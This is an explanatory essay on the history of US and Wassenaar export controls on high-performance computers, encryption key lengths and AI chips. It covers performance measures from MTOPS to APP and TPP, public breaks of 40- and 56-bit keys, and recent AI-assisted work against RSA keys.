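The next increase in the limit went wrong in a different way. In August 2001 a lobby group of American computer companies asked the government for a higher limit. On 28 December the administration told Congress that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, which reached nearly 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available in early 2002, and named ten companies that would make them.

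For GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), auditors contacted all ten companies. As of May, only Unisys was making such a server. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later and some had no plans to, because there was little software or demand for such a powerful machine. A market research firm's data showed that companies had shipped none in the first three months of the year. Unisys's head of government affairs also co-chaired the lobby group.

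The Commerce Department could have checked the forecast with a formal study of foreign availability. Its officials told GAO they had not done one because the industry had made its case informally. They had looked at the companies' websites, where the auditors found little to support the claim. Senior officials also said the department lacked the resources for such studies.

The rise came more from added processors than from faster chips. The limit of 28,000 MTOPS was based on a computer with eight processors, at about 3,250 MTOPS each, and the limit of 190,000 on one with 32 processors, at about 5,900 each. The number of processors had quadrupled, while the MTOPS per processor had not quite doubled. The administration was treating the much larger machine as ordinary, although hardly anyone was selling it yet.

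The old limit was not holding back many sales, either. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 licence applications for computers of 85,000 MTOPS or more and approved 15 of them, including six for China. Japan, the other main exporter, sold no computers of this kind to China, Russia or India that year. Companies might have sold more without the licence requirement, but these figures show little sign of an urgent problem.

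Computers up to the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the US Defense Department's own computing needs. Defense officials said the limit was based on the market and on what the government could control, not on military uses. A 2001 report from the US nuclear weapons agency had concluded that computers starting at 10,000 MTOPS, one-nineteenth of the new limit, would be of significant use to Chinese weapons designers.

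The licence also gave the government a chance to inspect the computer later, but China decided when inspections could take place, and in January 2002 American officials had more than 700 outstanding. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that some of these were for computers that no longer needed a licence.

### Whether a cluster equals a large computer

In reply to the audit, the Commerce Department said its review had been thorough. It admitted that the market for the new servers "may not have materialized as quickly as anticipated", but thought the delay mattered little because buyers could cluster cheap machines. To support this, it quoted GAO's own finding from 2000 that clusters had made the controls ineffective.

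The State Department agreed that the report to Congress had gaps but still thought that governments could no longer control fast computers. It argued that weapons designers could do most of their work on unlicensed machines, though slightly more slowly. Los Alamos and Livermore were themselves moving to networks of smaller computers. Some countries under the controls might be among the best at building such clusters, and only a few kinds of calculation ran badly on clusters.

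The Defense Department's official reply said only that it was reviewing the controls. Its October 2001 study had found that clusters did not match the overall performance of the large computers that American companies sold, and that foreign clusters did not justify lifting controls on every class of fast computer. The department's staff disagreed. According to GAO, the science and technology office and the technology security policy office thought that countries of concern could build clusters of more than 190,000 MTOPS. Officials at the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Technology Security Administration thought that those countries still faced serious obstacles and that the controls still worked.

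GAO used clusters in 2000 to show that the limit didn't work, and in 2002 it criticised the government for raising the limit. Both positions can be right, because a limit of 85,000 didn't stop a capable country from getting that much computing power but did force it to use time and skilled labour to build a cluster. Once the limit was 190,000, the same country could buy a finished machine with the maker's software and support.

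The State Department has the better case on whether the control could deny anyone the computing power to design weapons, but GAO does on how the government made its decision. If a limit can only cause delay, the government needs to know how long the delay is and what it is worth, and nobody had worked this out. The delay was probably short for calculations that run well on a cluster. For others, a limit on large single machines could still matter a good deal, which is a reason to control those machines by something other than their total speed.

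### A measure fixed in law

The United States also moved ahead of its partners. The Federal Register (2002) printed a second rule directly after the one that set the 190,000 limit. This rule raised the US list entry for computers from 6,500 MTOPS to 28,000, a change Wassenaar members had agreed to fifteen months earlier, on 1 December 2000. Other members complained that the United States had gone to 190,000 alone. The Commerce Department answered that the limit on the US list was still 28,000 and that the higher figure was only a licence exception. GAO replied that the practical effect was the same, since American exporters needed no licence below 190,000 and some members had no such exception.

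Most Wassenaar members wanted to go further and take computers off the list. In December 2001 the European Union proposed removing the MTOPS limit. The United States refused, partly because the 1998 act expressed its requirements in MTOPS. It suggested a common limit of 190,000 MTOPS instead.

The President could change the number by sending Congress a report, but replacing the measure seemed to need a new law because it was written into a statute. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending the controls because no meaningful standard existed, but he kept them because the act required it. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's computer provisions. American exporters were still rating their machines in MTOPS in December 2005, when the Wassenaar members agreed on a different measure.

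## Limits on encryption key length, 1992 to today

While the US government was raising its limits on computer speed in the 1990s, it also restricted the length of the keys in exported encryption products. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications but cannot read them if they are strongly encrypted, so the limit had to be low enough for the NSA to break the keys. But customers wanted keys long enough to stop criminals and competitors, who could buy faster computers every year.

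### Key length and exhaustive search

Encryption software scrambles a message with a mathematical procedure, called a cipher, and a key, which is a string of bits. An eavesdropper who knows the cipher but not the key can try every possible key until one produces readable text, a method called exhaustive search or brute force.

A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each added bit doubles the eavesdropper's work. Schneier (2026) points out in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* that an added bit makes very little extra work for the user. A 56-bit key is 16 bits longer than a 40-bit key, so searching for it takes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as much work.

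The search times below assume a machine that tests 88.8 billion keys a second. Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* gives that speed for a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil liberties group, built in 1998.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 thousand trillion | 9.4 days |
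| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 6.6 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

On average the eavesdropper finds the key halfway through, in half the time shown.

A machine a thousand times as fast can break keys only about ten bits longer. This helps someone who uses 128-bit keys, but it made it difficult for a government to set a maximum key length that only its own agency could break. An agency that can search a thousand times as fast as a criminal gang has an advantage of only about ten bits, and if computers double in speed every 18 months, the gang will reach the agency's present ability in 15 years.

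### How 40 bits became the limit

In the early 1990s US law treated most encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the NSA. In 1992 the department created a faster procedure for mass-market software. According to *Encryption Export Controls* (Grimmett, 2001), a report for Congress, it became known as the Software Publishers Association agreement, after the industry's trade group. The department generally let companies export commercial encryption with 40-bit keys.

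The department allowed some exports of software with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), but only to banks and to foreign subsidiaries under American control. DES, the US government's standard for unclassified data, had a 56-bit key. IBM's original cipher had a 128-bit key, but the company reportedly shortened it after discussions with the NSA. Critics suspected that the NSA wanted a cipher it could still break. In 1977 two cryptographers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a design for a $20 million machine that would find one DES key a day.

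If a $20 million machine could find a 56-bit key in a day, a 40-bit key offered very little protection against a government. It gave some protection against everyone else, partly because RC4, a common exportable cipher, was a trade secret. Few people outside the government and the company that owned RC4 could have written a program to search for keys. Then somebody posted RC4 anonymously on the internet. *Re: SSL challenge -- broken!* (1995), a message to the cypherpunks, a mailing list of privacy activists and programmers, pointed out that virtually anyone could now try to break a 40-bit key. 40-bit keys therefore protected customers less than before, for a reason unrelated to computer speed.

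### Volunteers break the keys

In July 1995 the programmer Hal Finney published a recording of a web session that the export version of Netscape's browser had encrypted, and challenged people to read it. Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, announced the answer in *SSL challenge -- broken* (1995). A second group found the key at almost the same time. More breaks followed, most of them in response to prize challenges from the company RSA:

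| Date | Key | Machines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| August 1995 | 40 bits | Computers of about 200 volunteers | 32 hours |
| January 1996 | 40 bits | One graphics computer | Under 8 days |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | A cluster at Berkeley and some other machines | 3.5 hours |
| Spring 1997 | 56 bits (DES) | Up to 14,000 computers in a day | About 90 days |
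| Early 1998 | 56 bits (DES) | Volunteers' computers | 39 days |
| July 1998 | 56 bits (DES) | The EFF machine | 56 hours |
| January 1999 | 56 bits (DES) | The EFF machine and volunteers' computers | 22 hours |

Luck strongly affected some of these search times. By Clayton's figures, the EFF machine found its key after trying a quarter of the possible keys, while the volunteers in early 1998 tried 88 percent. At its reported speed, the Berkeley search covered about a third of the 40-bit keys and would have needed 11 hours to try them all.

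The single graphics computer belonged to a company that was advertising it. In a press release that Khare (1996) forwarded in *More about last Netscape SSL cracking*, the company put the cost of breaking a session at $584, while Netscape had estimated at least $10,000. The company spread the computer's $83,000 price over three years and charged for 7.7 days, the average search time. It left out electricity and staff and assumed that the machine was never idle. Even at several times that cost, a 40-bit key was a poor way to protect a valuable transaction.

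Doligez's machines tried 850,000 keys a second in 1995. Three years later, the EFF machine was about 104,000 times as fast. That more than offset the move from 40 to 56 bits, which multiplies the number of possible keys by 65,536. The comparison is rough because the ciphers differed and the EFF had designed special chips, but a 56-bit key in July 1998 was about as easy to break in public as a 40-bit key had been in August 1995.

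### From 40 bits to any length

The US government first tried to make key length matter less. In October 1996 the Clinton administration moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. It also let companies export products with any key length if the products had key recovery, in which a third party keeps an extra key that the police or an intelligence agency can obtain to read the messages. Companies could export 56-bit products without key recovery if they agreed to develop a recovery system within two years.

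With key recovery, officials could have read messages protected by 128-bit keys as easily as those protected by 40-bit keys. The international edition of Lotus Notes, an office program, used a version of this idea. It had 64-bit keys but gave the NSA 24 bits of each, so the agency had to find only the other 40, while anyone else had to find all 64.

Businesses and privacy groups objected to the government's role in deciding who would hold the extra keys and who could use them. Foreign customers also had little reason to buy a product that an American agency could open. In September 1998 the administration stopped requiring companies to promise key recovery in order to export 56-bit products. After a single technical review, companies could export them to all but seven countries, which the US listed as state supporters of terrorism.

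Until December 1998, a general note in the Wassenaar rules exempted mass-market software whatever its key length. That month the members adopted a new note that exempted mass-market products only up to 64 bits and required members to review exports with longer keys. The change formally tightened the rules, although 64 bits was more than the United States then allowed.

The Internet Architecture Board and the group that manages internet standards protested in *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998). They estimated that a company or criminal organisation could break a 64-bit key in less than a day for about $2,500, after "a modest capital investment". They didn't show the calculation, but the figure is plausible. In 1993 the cryptographer Michael Wiener had designed a $10 million machine that would find a DES key in 21 minutes. A 64-bit key takes 256 times as long, or 3.7 days, so finding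 one a day would have taken about $37 million worth of machines. If chips improved tenfold in the next five years, the price in 1998 was about $3.7 million, or $3,400 per key over three years of daily use. But few criminals had $3.7 million to invest. Volunteers with ordinary computers were still working on a 64-bit challenge in October 2001, after 1,470 days, and had covered 60 percent of the keys.

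The United States gave up most of its length limits soon afterwards. Under a policy announced in September 1999 and in force from 14 January 2000, companies could export encryption of any key length to non-government buyers after a technical review, and retail products to government buyers too. The seven countries remained excluded. Exporters had to report some sales of products above 64 bits, so key length now mainly affected reporting requirements. In October 2000 the government dropped the distinction between government and private buyers for 23 countries, including the members of the European Union. That December the Wassenaar members removed the 64-bit limit from their mass-market note.

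### Why the limit fell

People who lived through these changes disagree about what caused them. In *On 40-bit encryption*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Trei (2014) argues that the public breaks made 40-bit encryption a laughing stock and drove foreign customers away from American software. Trei was replying to Sandy Harris, who thought the main cause was a lawsuit by Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student.

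Trei, who helped organise some of the breaks, remembers the government raising the limit to 56 bits "within a few months". It took about fourteen months, and the first offer came with the key recovery condition, as Bao (2014), also in *On 40-bit encryption*, pointed out. (Trei also remembers the 1995 break as taking 300 PCs three weeks, which is longer than either of the searches recorded at the time.) The government dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit encryption two months after the EFF broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours. This was an odd length to choose if officials wanted to give customers adequate protection. The NSA can't have learned much from the breaks about how quickly it could search for a key. The breaks' main effect was probably on customers, who no longer had to rely on other people's claims about how quickly a key could be found.

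According to Grimmett, a study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, released in January 1996, found rival encryption products from countries such as Britain, Germany and Israel. It found that export controls had reduced American companies' market share in 14 countries and had little or no effect in seven others, and that overall the companies were still keeping pace with foreign demand. The government had no legal duty to act on such findings, because the arms export law didn't require officials to consider foreign availability, and the 1996 order that moved encryption to the Commerce Department exempted it from that department's foreign availability rules. Computer makers, by contrast, could cite a law that required the President to report on foreign supply.

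Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, the text that programmers write and read. A federal court in California ruled in 1996 that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one. It held that the licensing rules were unconstitutional because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadlines and did not provide for review by a court. The administration announced its new policy four months later. The January 2000 rules were less restrictive for source code, and in February the Commerce Department told Bernstein that he could post his program.

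The timing suggests that the case mattered, at least for source code. The case is a weaker explanation for finished products, which the government could have tried to keep under a limit. Officials did risk losing all the rules, because the panel had refused to separate those on source code from the rest. But the full appeals court had withdrawn the panel's opinion at the end of September 1999 to rehear the case, and courts elsewhere were divided on the same question.

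Commercial demand best explains the order of the changes. In May 1997 the Commerce Department agreed to approve encryption of any length designed for financial transactions, when most other exporters were still limited to 40 bits or the key recovery deal. The 1998 policy did the same for insurance companies, health organisations, many online shops and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. The 1999 policy added nearly everyone outside government. Officials removed the limit for one group of customers after another, starting with those for whom weak encryption was most obviously expensive. If broken keys had been the main reason, one might expect them to have raised the limit for all customers in steps. By June 1999 industry witnesses were telling Congress that 128 bits had become the worldwide standard, which was incompatible with any version of the 56-bit limit.

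The breaks also supported the commercial argument. Software companies could complain for years that 40 bits was too short, but after August 1995 their customers could see proof of it.

### Export-grade encryption in 2015

Changing the rules could not remove the weak encryption that the limits had introduced into browsers and servers. A browser and a web server start a secure connection by agreeing on a cipher that both support. In the 1990s programmers added weak "export-grade" ciphers to American servers so that the servers could communicate with exported browsers. After 2000 hardly anyone needed those ciphers, but many browsers and servers still contained the code for them.

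In March 2015 researchers disclosed an attack called FREAK, and in May a related one called Logjam. Each let an attacker who controlled part of the network between a browser and a server make them use export-grade keys, even if they normally used strong encryption. The attacker could then break the weak key and read or change the traffic.

The FREAK and Logjam attacks both depended on 512-bit keys being used at the start of a connection, when the two computers establish a shared key. FREAK affected connections that used RSA for this step, and Logjam affected those that used Diffie-Hellman. When researchers first broke a 512-bit RSA challenge, in 1999, the work took more than seven months and nearly 300 machines, plus a Cray supercomputer for the last stage. By 2015, an attacker could rent enough computers to break such a key within hours.

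Americans were vulnerable too, although the export limits had never restricted the encryption they could use at home. Software makers responded by disabling the old options, 15 years after the limits had mostly disappeared. An outdated limit on computer speed may cost a company some sales, but it doesn't usually leave a security weakness in other people's computers.

### The Wassenaar entry now

Recent editions of the Wassenaar list still cover products that keep data confidential with a symmetric cipher, in which sender and recipient share one key, if that key is longer than 56 bits. The threshold is 512 bits for RSA and ordinary Diffie-Hellman, and 112 bits for methods based on elliptic curves. In December 2018 members added three newer families of algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. The list gives no key length for these, so it covers products that use them at any length.

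Modern products normally use symmetric keys of 128 or 256 bits, so almost any serious encryption product exceeds the threshold. Whether it needs a licence depends mostly on the exemptions. Members exempt mass-market products if the public can buy them freely and install them without much help from the supplier, but cannot easily change their encryption. The entry also excludes encryption used only to check a user's identity or sign a document.

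The 56-bit limit has therefore not been raised, because it is now almost irrelevant to ordinary products, most of which are exempt if they exceed it. It still lets governments legally control specialised equipment, such as encryption systems for a foreign ministry, but any limit from 56 to 127 bits would do that about as well.

### How secure is a 1,024-bit key?

The September 1998 policy also cleared public-key products with keys of up to 1,024 bits, according to FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update*. Although such a key is about 18 times as long as a 56-bit DES key, cryptographers have usually rated a 1,024-bit RSA key about as strong as an 80-bit symmetric key. An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can find the two primes can work out the private key. Factoring the product to find them is far quicker than trying every possible key.

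That rating depends on the best known method of attack, and methods improve. In September 2026, two factoring records were broken 16 days apart. Eric Lu factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number (Cook 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Stephen Weis then used Anthropic's AI model Claude to adapt existing factoring software for graphics processors and factored the 896-bit challenge number. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic 2026) describes the processors as idle. The job took ten days and used about 30 years of processor time, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele 2026).

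Researchers also found a way to forge signatures without factoring the key. RSA keys can sign documents as well as protect messages, and TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) described the attack that September as practical against 1,024-bit keys. In November cryptographers from Google DeepMind, the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria reported that two AI agents had repeated it far more cheaply. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, gives these costs:

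| Attack on a 1,024-bit RSA key | Cost in years of work for one processor core |
|---|---|
| Factor the key | 500,000 to 1 million (estimate) |
| Forge one signature, September 2026 | 1,380 |
| Forge one signature, November 2026 | 391 |

The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and ran 336 experiments. Their calculation took 3.2 days on up to 300,000 cores, compared with five months for the September experiment. Most of the saving came from faster code and better organisation, so the mathematics of the attack changed little between the last two rows.

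Forgery in November took 1,300 to 2,600 times less computation than factoring, equivalent to a difference of 10 or 11 bits in symmetric key length. Both attacks apply to the same kind of key, so the key's strength depends on where its owner uses it. The forger has to send the signing device about four billion requests and choose much of the data that it signs. The attack doesn't work if the device computes a digest of each message itself, as many do. The agents tested the attack on a simulated device, whereas the September group used real signing hardware.

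The same collaboration found a theoretical way to save work when factoring many keys. An attacker would first do some shared preparation, which takes about as much work as factoring one key, and could then factor each 1,024-bit key with about a thirtieth of the usual work. Factoring a hundred keys would take about 4.3 times as much work as factoring one does today. The method saves no work on a single key. Nobody has implemented it, and the figure of a thirtieth comes from a mathematical model. If that figure holds up, the security of one person's key will depend partly on how many other people use keys of the same length.

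Despite these results, nobody has publicly factored a 1,024-bit RSA key, and US standards have long forbidden new signatures with keys that short. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) describes keys of 2,048 bits and more as still secure. The September attack lowered the estimated security of 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit keys in some uses, but not enough for anyone to forge signatures in practice.

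A symmetric key can also be weaker than its length suggests. In September 1995 Ian Goldberg and David Wagner found that Netscape's browser chose its keys predictably, so they could recover one within hours on a single workstation. The flaw also affected the 128-bit American version. Bao gives another example, a Microsoft system for remote connections that people took for 128-bit encryption but that offered only 56 bits. A licensing officer who looked up the key length would have classified both products as strong.

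Newer algorithms have the same problem. In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic used an AI model to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), no system in use was affected. On 2 December the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some encryption in use but posed no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA, in separate guidance, suggested larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet move to quantum-resistant methods. The experts whom Geller (2026) cites in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had broken modern encryption,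 which some readers had inferred from the warnings. They still advised businesses to adopt the quantum-resistant algorithms quickly.

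## A new computer measure, 2006 to 2021

In December 2005 the Wassenaar members stopped adjusting the MTOPS limit and replaced the measure with adjusted peak performance (APP), which rates a computer in weighted teraflops (WT). A teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second. The members set the limit at 0.75 WT, and the United States adopted it on 24 April 2006.

Changing the measure did not require a new law. In February 2006 the President sent Congress the report that the defence act of 1998 required for a new limit, and gave the limit in WT. In 2023 the act still referred to the old measure, composite theoretical performance.

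### Why CTP ranked computers badly

In 2004 the US Departments of Defense and Energy assessed the government's computing needs and the results of benchmark tests. They concluded that governments could still control one class of machine, high-end computers built to special order, especially vector computers such as the Cray C90. A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole row of numbers, which suits some scientific work well.

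The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) gave two reasons why CTP did not separate these machines from computers built from cheap processors. First, CTP understated the performance of vector computers compared with large groups of ordinary processors. Second, it gave credit for operations on short numbers, which ordinary processors had become very good at because their makers had added special instructions for sound and video. This credit overstated the ordinary processors' value for scientific work by up to a factor of two.

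Officials had considered alternatives since 1999, but each was hard to define or required more confidential data from makers. One idea was to include the speed at which data moves through the machine. APP leaves this out, whereas CTP lowered the rating of some computers with slow connections between their processors. APP allows for differences in design only through a fixed weight for each type of processor.

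### How to calculate APP

The exporter first finds how many floating-point additions and multiplications each processor can complete in one clock cycle, counting only those on numbers of 64 bits or more. An instruction that multiplies and adds in one go counts as two operations. Multiplying by the clock frequency gives the processor's rate, R. The exporter then adds up the weighted rates of all the processors:

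APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. BIS called the 0.3 figure "a rough approximation" of how the two types compared over a range of applications. A vector processor must have at least eight vector registers, which store the rows of numbers, and each must hold at least 64 numbers. Ordinary processors therefore don't qualify on the basis of their short vector instructions.

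In one C90 processor, the floating-point adder and multiplier each deliver 480 million results per second, so R is 960 million operations per second. Multiplying by the weight of 0.9 gives 864 million, or 0.00086 WT. The processor's units for division, whole numbers and logic, which all counted towards its CTP, add nothing to its APP.

BIS also had to convert several smaller limits from MTOPS to WT. For each, it looked for a chip with the right CTP, calculated the chip's APP and rounded up. This allows a comparison between the C90 and an ordinary chip:

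| | CTP (MTOPS) | APP (WT) |
|---|---|---|
| One C90 processor | 1,440 | 0.00086 |
| Ordinary chip | 2,000 | 0.0004 |

The ordinary chip is faster than the C90 when measured by CTP, but has less than half the C90's performance when measured by APP, which is the result the officials wanted.

The conversions also show that there is no fixed ratio between MTOPS and WT. A limit of 12,000 MTOPS became 0.003 WT, while a limit of 28,000 MTOPS in another part of the rules became 0.002 WT. BIS didn't explain why the higher MTOPS limit became the lower WT limit, and it looks like a mistake.

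### The new limit of 0.75 WT

The new limit was much higher than the old one of 190,000 MTOPS, though how much higher depends on the machine. By the figures above, a computer could now contain about six times as many C90 processors without needing a licence. For computers made of ordinary processors that share a memory, BIS's conversions imply 12 to 15 times as many. Over the four years since the previous rise, these increases amount to a doubling every 13 to 19 months, about the same pace as in the MTOPS years.

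BIS expected the change to cut licence applications for fast computers by about 90 percent, or six applications in six months. Even under the old limit, then, few sales had needed a licence.

One argument for the 0.75 WT limit was that China already had clusters of ordinary computers on the list of the world's 500 fastest. APP still did not cover such clusters, because it kept CTP's exemption for computers joined over a local network. The new rules mostly gave up on controlling clusters and concentrated on large machines with specially designed connections, which buyers could not easily assemble themselves. This was a reasonable choice given the arguments of 2000 and 2002.

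GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), published two months after the limit took effect, found that the President's report did not fully address the three requirements of the 1998 act. GAO had made similar complaints about the limits of 28,000 and 190,000 MTOPS. This time the government had at least studied its own computers first. But what American laboratories buy is weak evidence of the smallest machine that would be useful to a foreign weapons designer, which the Stanford group had tried to identify in 1995.

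The members set a separate limit of 0.04 WT for the software and know-how needed to develop or produce computers. They based it on chip makers' forecasts for the end of 2007. BIS gave the example of a two-core Itanium running at 4 gigahertz, which it rated at 0.0384 WT. Intel never sold an Itanium that fast. The rating is also odd because it implies 32 operations per cycle, while a two-core Itanium of the time could do eight. This was the second time in four years that a forecast about Itanium had helped to set an overly generous limit.

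While rewriting the rules, BIS deleted an outdated 500 MTOPS threshold that it admitted it had "repeatedly overlooked". The government had to notify Congress before it licensed computers above that threshold for military or police buyers in countries that it listed as supporting terrorism. The exception for computers at or below 500 MTOPS had been pointless since 1998, when the main control level rose from 260 to 2,000 MTOPS. BIS kept another old limit for the same countries, which started at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of Intel's 386 chip from the 1980s, and converted it to 0.00001 WT. By 2011 that limit had risen to 0.0128 WT.

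### From 0.75 to 70 WT

The members raised the main limit seven times:

| Limit (WT) | Agreed at Wassenaar | In force in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | December 2005 | 24 April 2006 |
| 1.5 | December 2009 | 24 June 2011 |
| 3 | December 2011 | 2 July 2012 |
| 8 | December 2013 | 30 August 2014 |
| 12.5 | December 2015 | 20 September 2016 |
| 16 | December 2016 | 25 September 2017 |
| 29 | December 2017 | 24 October 2018 |
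| 70 | December 2021 | 14 March 2023 |

The first rise took the longest to reach American exporters. According to the Federal Register's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* (2011), the President did not send Congress the required report until February 2011, fourteen months after the members had agreed on 1.5 WT. By then the limit was already behind the market. Two large chip makers had announced processors with eight cores in the spring of 2010, and the Bureau of Industry and Security gave these as the reason for the next rise, to 3 WT. (A core is a complete processor on a chip that may hold several.)

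The later reasons were much the same. For the rise to 8 WT, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2014) cited chips with more cores and greater 64-bit speed in each core. When the Bureau raised the limit to 12.5 WT (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2016), it gave little explanation beyond a report to Congress. In 2017 officials wrote in the Federal Register that they needed to keep up with improvements such as "Moore's Law", the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. All these reasons concern what companies were selling, rather than what a foreign army could do with a computer between the old and new limits.

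When the limit rose to 29 WT in October 2018, BIS warned in the Federal Register that it would receive 600 more licence applications a year unless the limit rose again the next year. By comparison, in 2006 it had expected to save six applications in half a year. The members did not agree on another rise until December 2021.

The 600 applications may never have arrived. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) says that servers with 32 processor sockets had only approached 29 WT and were likely to exceed it in 2022 or soon after, with the newest chips. The bureau also expected the higher limit to make no difference to the number of applications. If hundreds of extra applications had been coming in each year, the new limit should have removed many of them.

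The members chose 70 WT to leave room for "a few years' growth". At the average pace of the earlier rises, that room would have lasted until about the start of 2025. The rise to 70 WT seems to be the most recent. According to CustomsMobile, a website that reprints trade regulations, American licence applications for computers still had to state an APP in August 2026.

### The pace of the rises

Between December 2005 and December 2021 the limit rose 93-fold, a doubling every 29 months. (Counting from the dates on which the American rules took effect gives 31 months.)

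| | Period | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for civilian buyers in Tier 3, in MTOPS | January 1996 to March 2002 | 27-fold | 15 months |
| Computer limit in WT | December 2005 to December 2021 | 93-fold | 29 months |
| World's fastest computer | November 2005 to November 2021 | 1,575-fold | 18 months |

The last row compares the top computers in 2006 and 2021 on the list of the 500 fastest, which ranks them by a standard test. BlueGene/L at the Livermore laboratory led in 2006 with 281 teraflops, and Japan's Fugaku led in 2021 with 442,000.

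The limit rose half as fast as in the MTOPS years, but it didn't necessarily fall further behind. Officials were following the largest servers that companies sold as ordinary products, and those improved more slowly than the record holders. Fugaku has 58 times as many cores as BlueGene/L had, which accounts for more than half of the doublings in the last row, but a bank buying a database server has no use for that many cores. The range of machines above the limit therefore widened over these 16 years. For a control meant to single out exceptional computers, this was a better outcome than the rapid rise from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS.

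### Short numbers and AI chips

APP counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, so a processor that can't handle 64-bit numbers has a rate of zero. This made sense for the simulations that worried officials in 2005. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits, and a simulation needs that precision because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps.

Neural networks, the technology behind current AI, consist largely of multiplications and additions on huge tables of numbers, and they work well even if each number is only approximate. Developers therefore use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and need smaller circuits, so a chip can process many more at once.

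Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020, can reach 19.5 teraflops in 64-bit arithmetic and 312 teraflops in 16-bit arithmetic. Only the 64-bit figure counts towards its APP, which is about 5.9 WT, a fifth of the 29 WT limit at the time. A chip with the same 64-bit speed that was poorly suited to AI would have the same rating. The A100 does have 64-bit performance to count, because Nvidia also sells it for scientific work, and eight of them would together exceed the limit if the rules for combining processors applied. Google's first AI chip, which the company began using in 2015, could perform 92 trillion 8-bit operations per second but no floating-point arithmetic, so any number of them would have an APP of zero.

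CTP would have registered both chips. So does total processing performance (TPP), the later American measure for AI chips, which multiplies operations per second by their length in bits. The table shows how much one floating-point operation counts under each measure, compared with a 64-bit one:

| Length of the numbers | CTP | APP | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 bits | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
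| 16 bits | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 bits | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 |

Suppose a chip can do four times as many operations when the numbers are a quarter as long. TPP counts its 16-bit and 64-bit speeds equally, but CTP counts its 16-bit speed as double its 64-bit speed, which is how sound and video instructions inflated the ratings of ordinary processors. The officials who designed APP fixed this by giving short numbers no weight. A weight smaller than CTP's, like the one in TPP, would still have counted the short-number operations that AI chips rely on, but it would also have kept some of the inflation, and in 2005 hardly anyone was buying computers for neural networks.

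The members added graphics processors to the calculation. A note that took effect in the United States in 2012 required exporters to include all accelerators that run at the same time as the main processor on the same chip. Graphics processors were becoming the standard hardware for neural networks in those years, but the calculation included only their 64-bit speed.

Officials were already counting 16-bit arithmetic in another entry on the list, which covers the know-how for designing certain processors, including those that handle radio and sound signals. In 2016 BIS raised a threshold in that entry from four 16-bit results per clock cycle to eight, because signal processors had improved. The threshold did not limit sales of finished chips.

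## The first AI chip limits, 2022 to 2024

The US government first restricted sales of finished AI chips by writing to the companies that designed them. On 26 August 2022 it told Nvidia that selling its A100, or the forthcoming H100, to China or Russia now required a licence. Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* reprints Nvidia's notice to investors. The requirement also covered any later Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 both in peak performance and in how fast it exchanged data with other chips. McGregor (2022), in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*, reported that Nvidia could lose up to $400 million in sales.

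Six weeks later, on 7 October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published limits that applied to every company. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) put them into force two weeks after that for exports to China. Officials wanted to hold back China's use of AI and supercomputers in weapons design, military planning and surveillance. They expected 1,600 extra licence applications a year and would refuse them by default, so the licence requirement was close to a ban.

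### Two limits at once

A chip needed a licence only if it reached both of these limits:

- **Processing.** Multiply the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length of each operation in bits. The limit was 4,800.
- **Transfer rate.** Add up the data the chip can exchange with other chips, in both directions. The limit was 600 gigabytes per second. Traffic between the chip and its working memory did not count.

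In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip scored differently at different bit lengths, the exporter had to use the highest score. Makers also advertise a higher speed for tables that contain many zeros, which the chip can skip, but the exporter had to use the speed for full tables.

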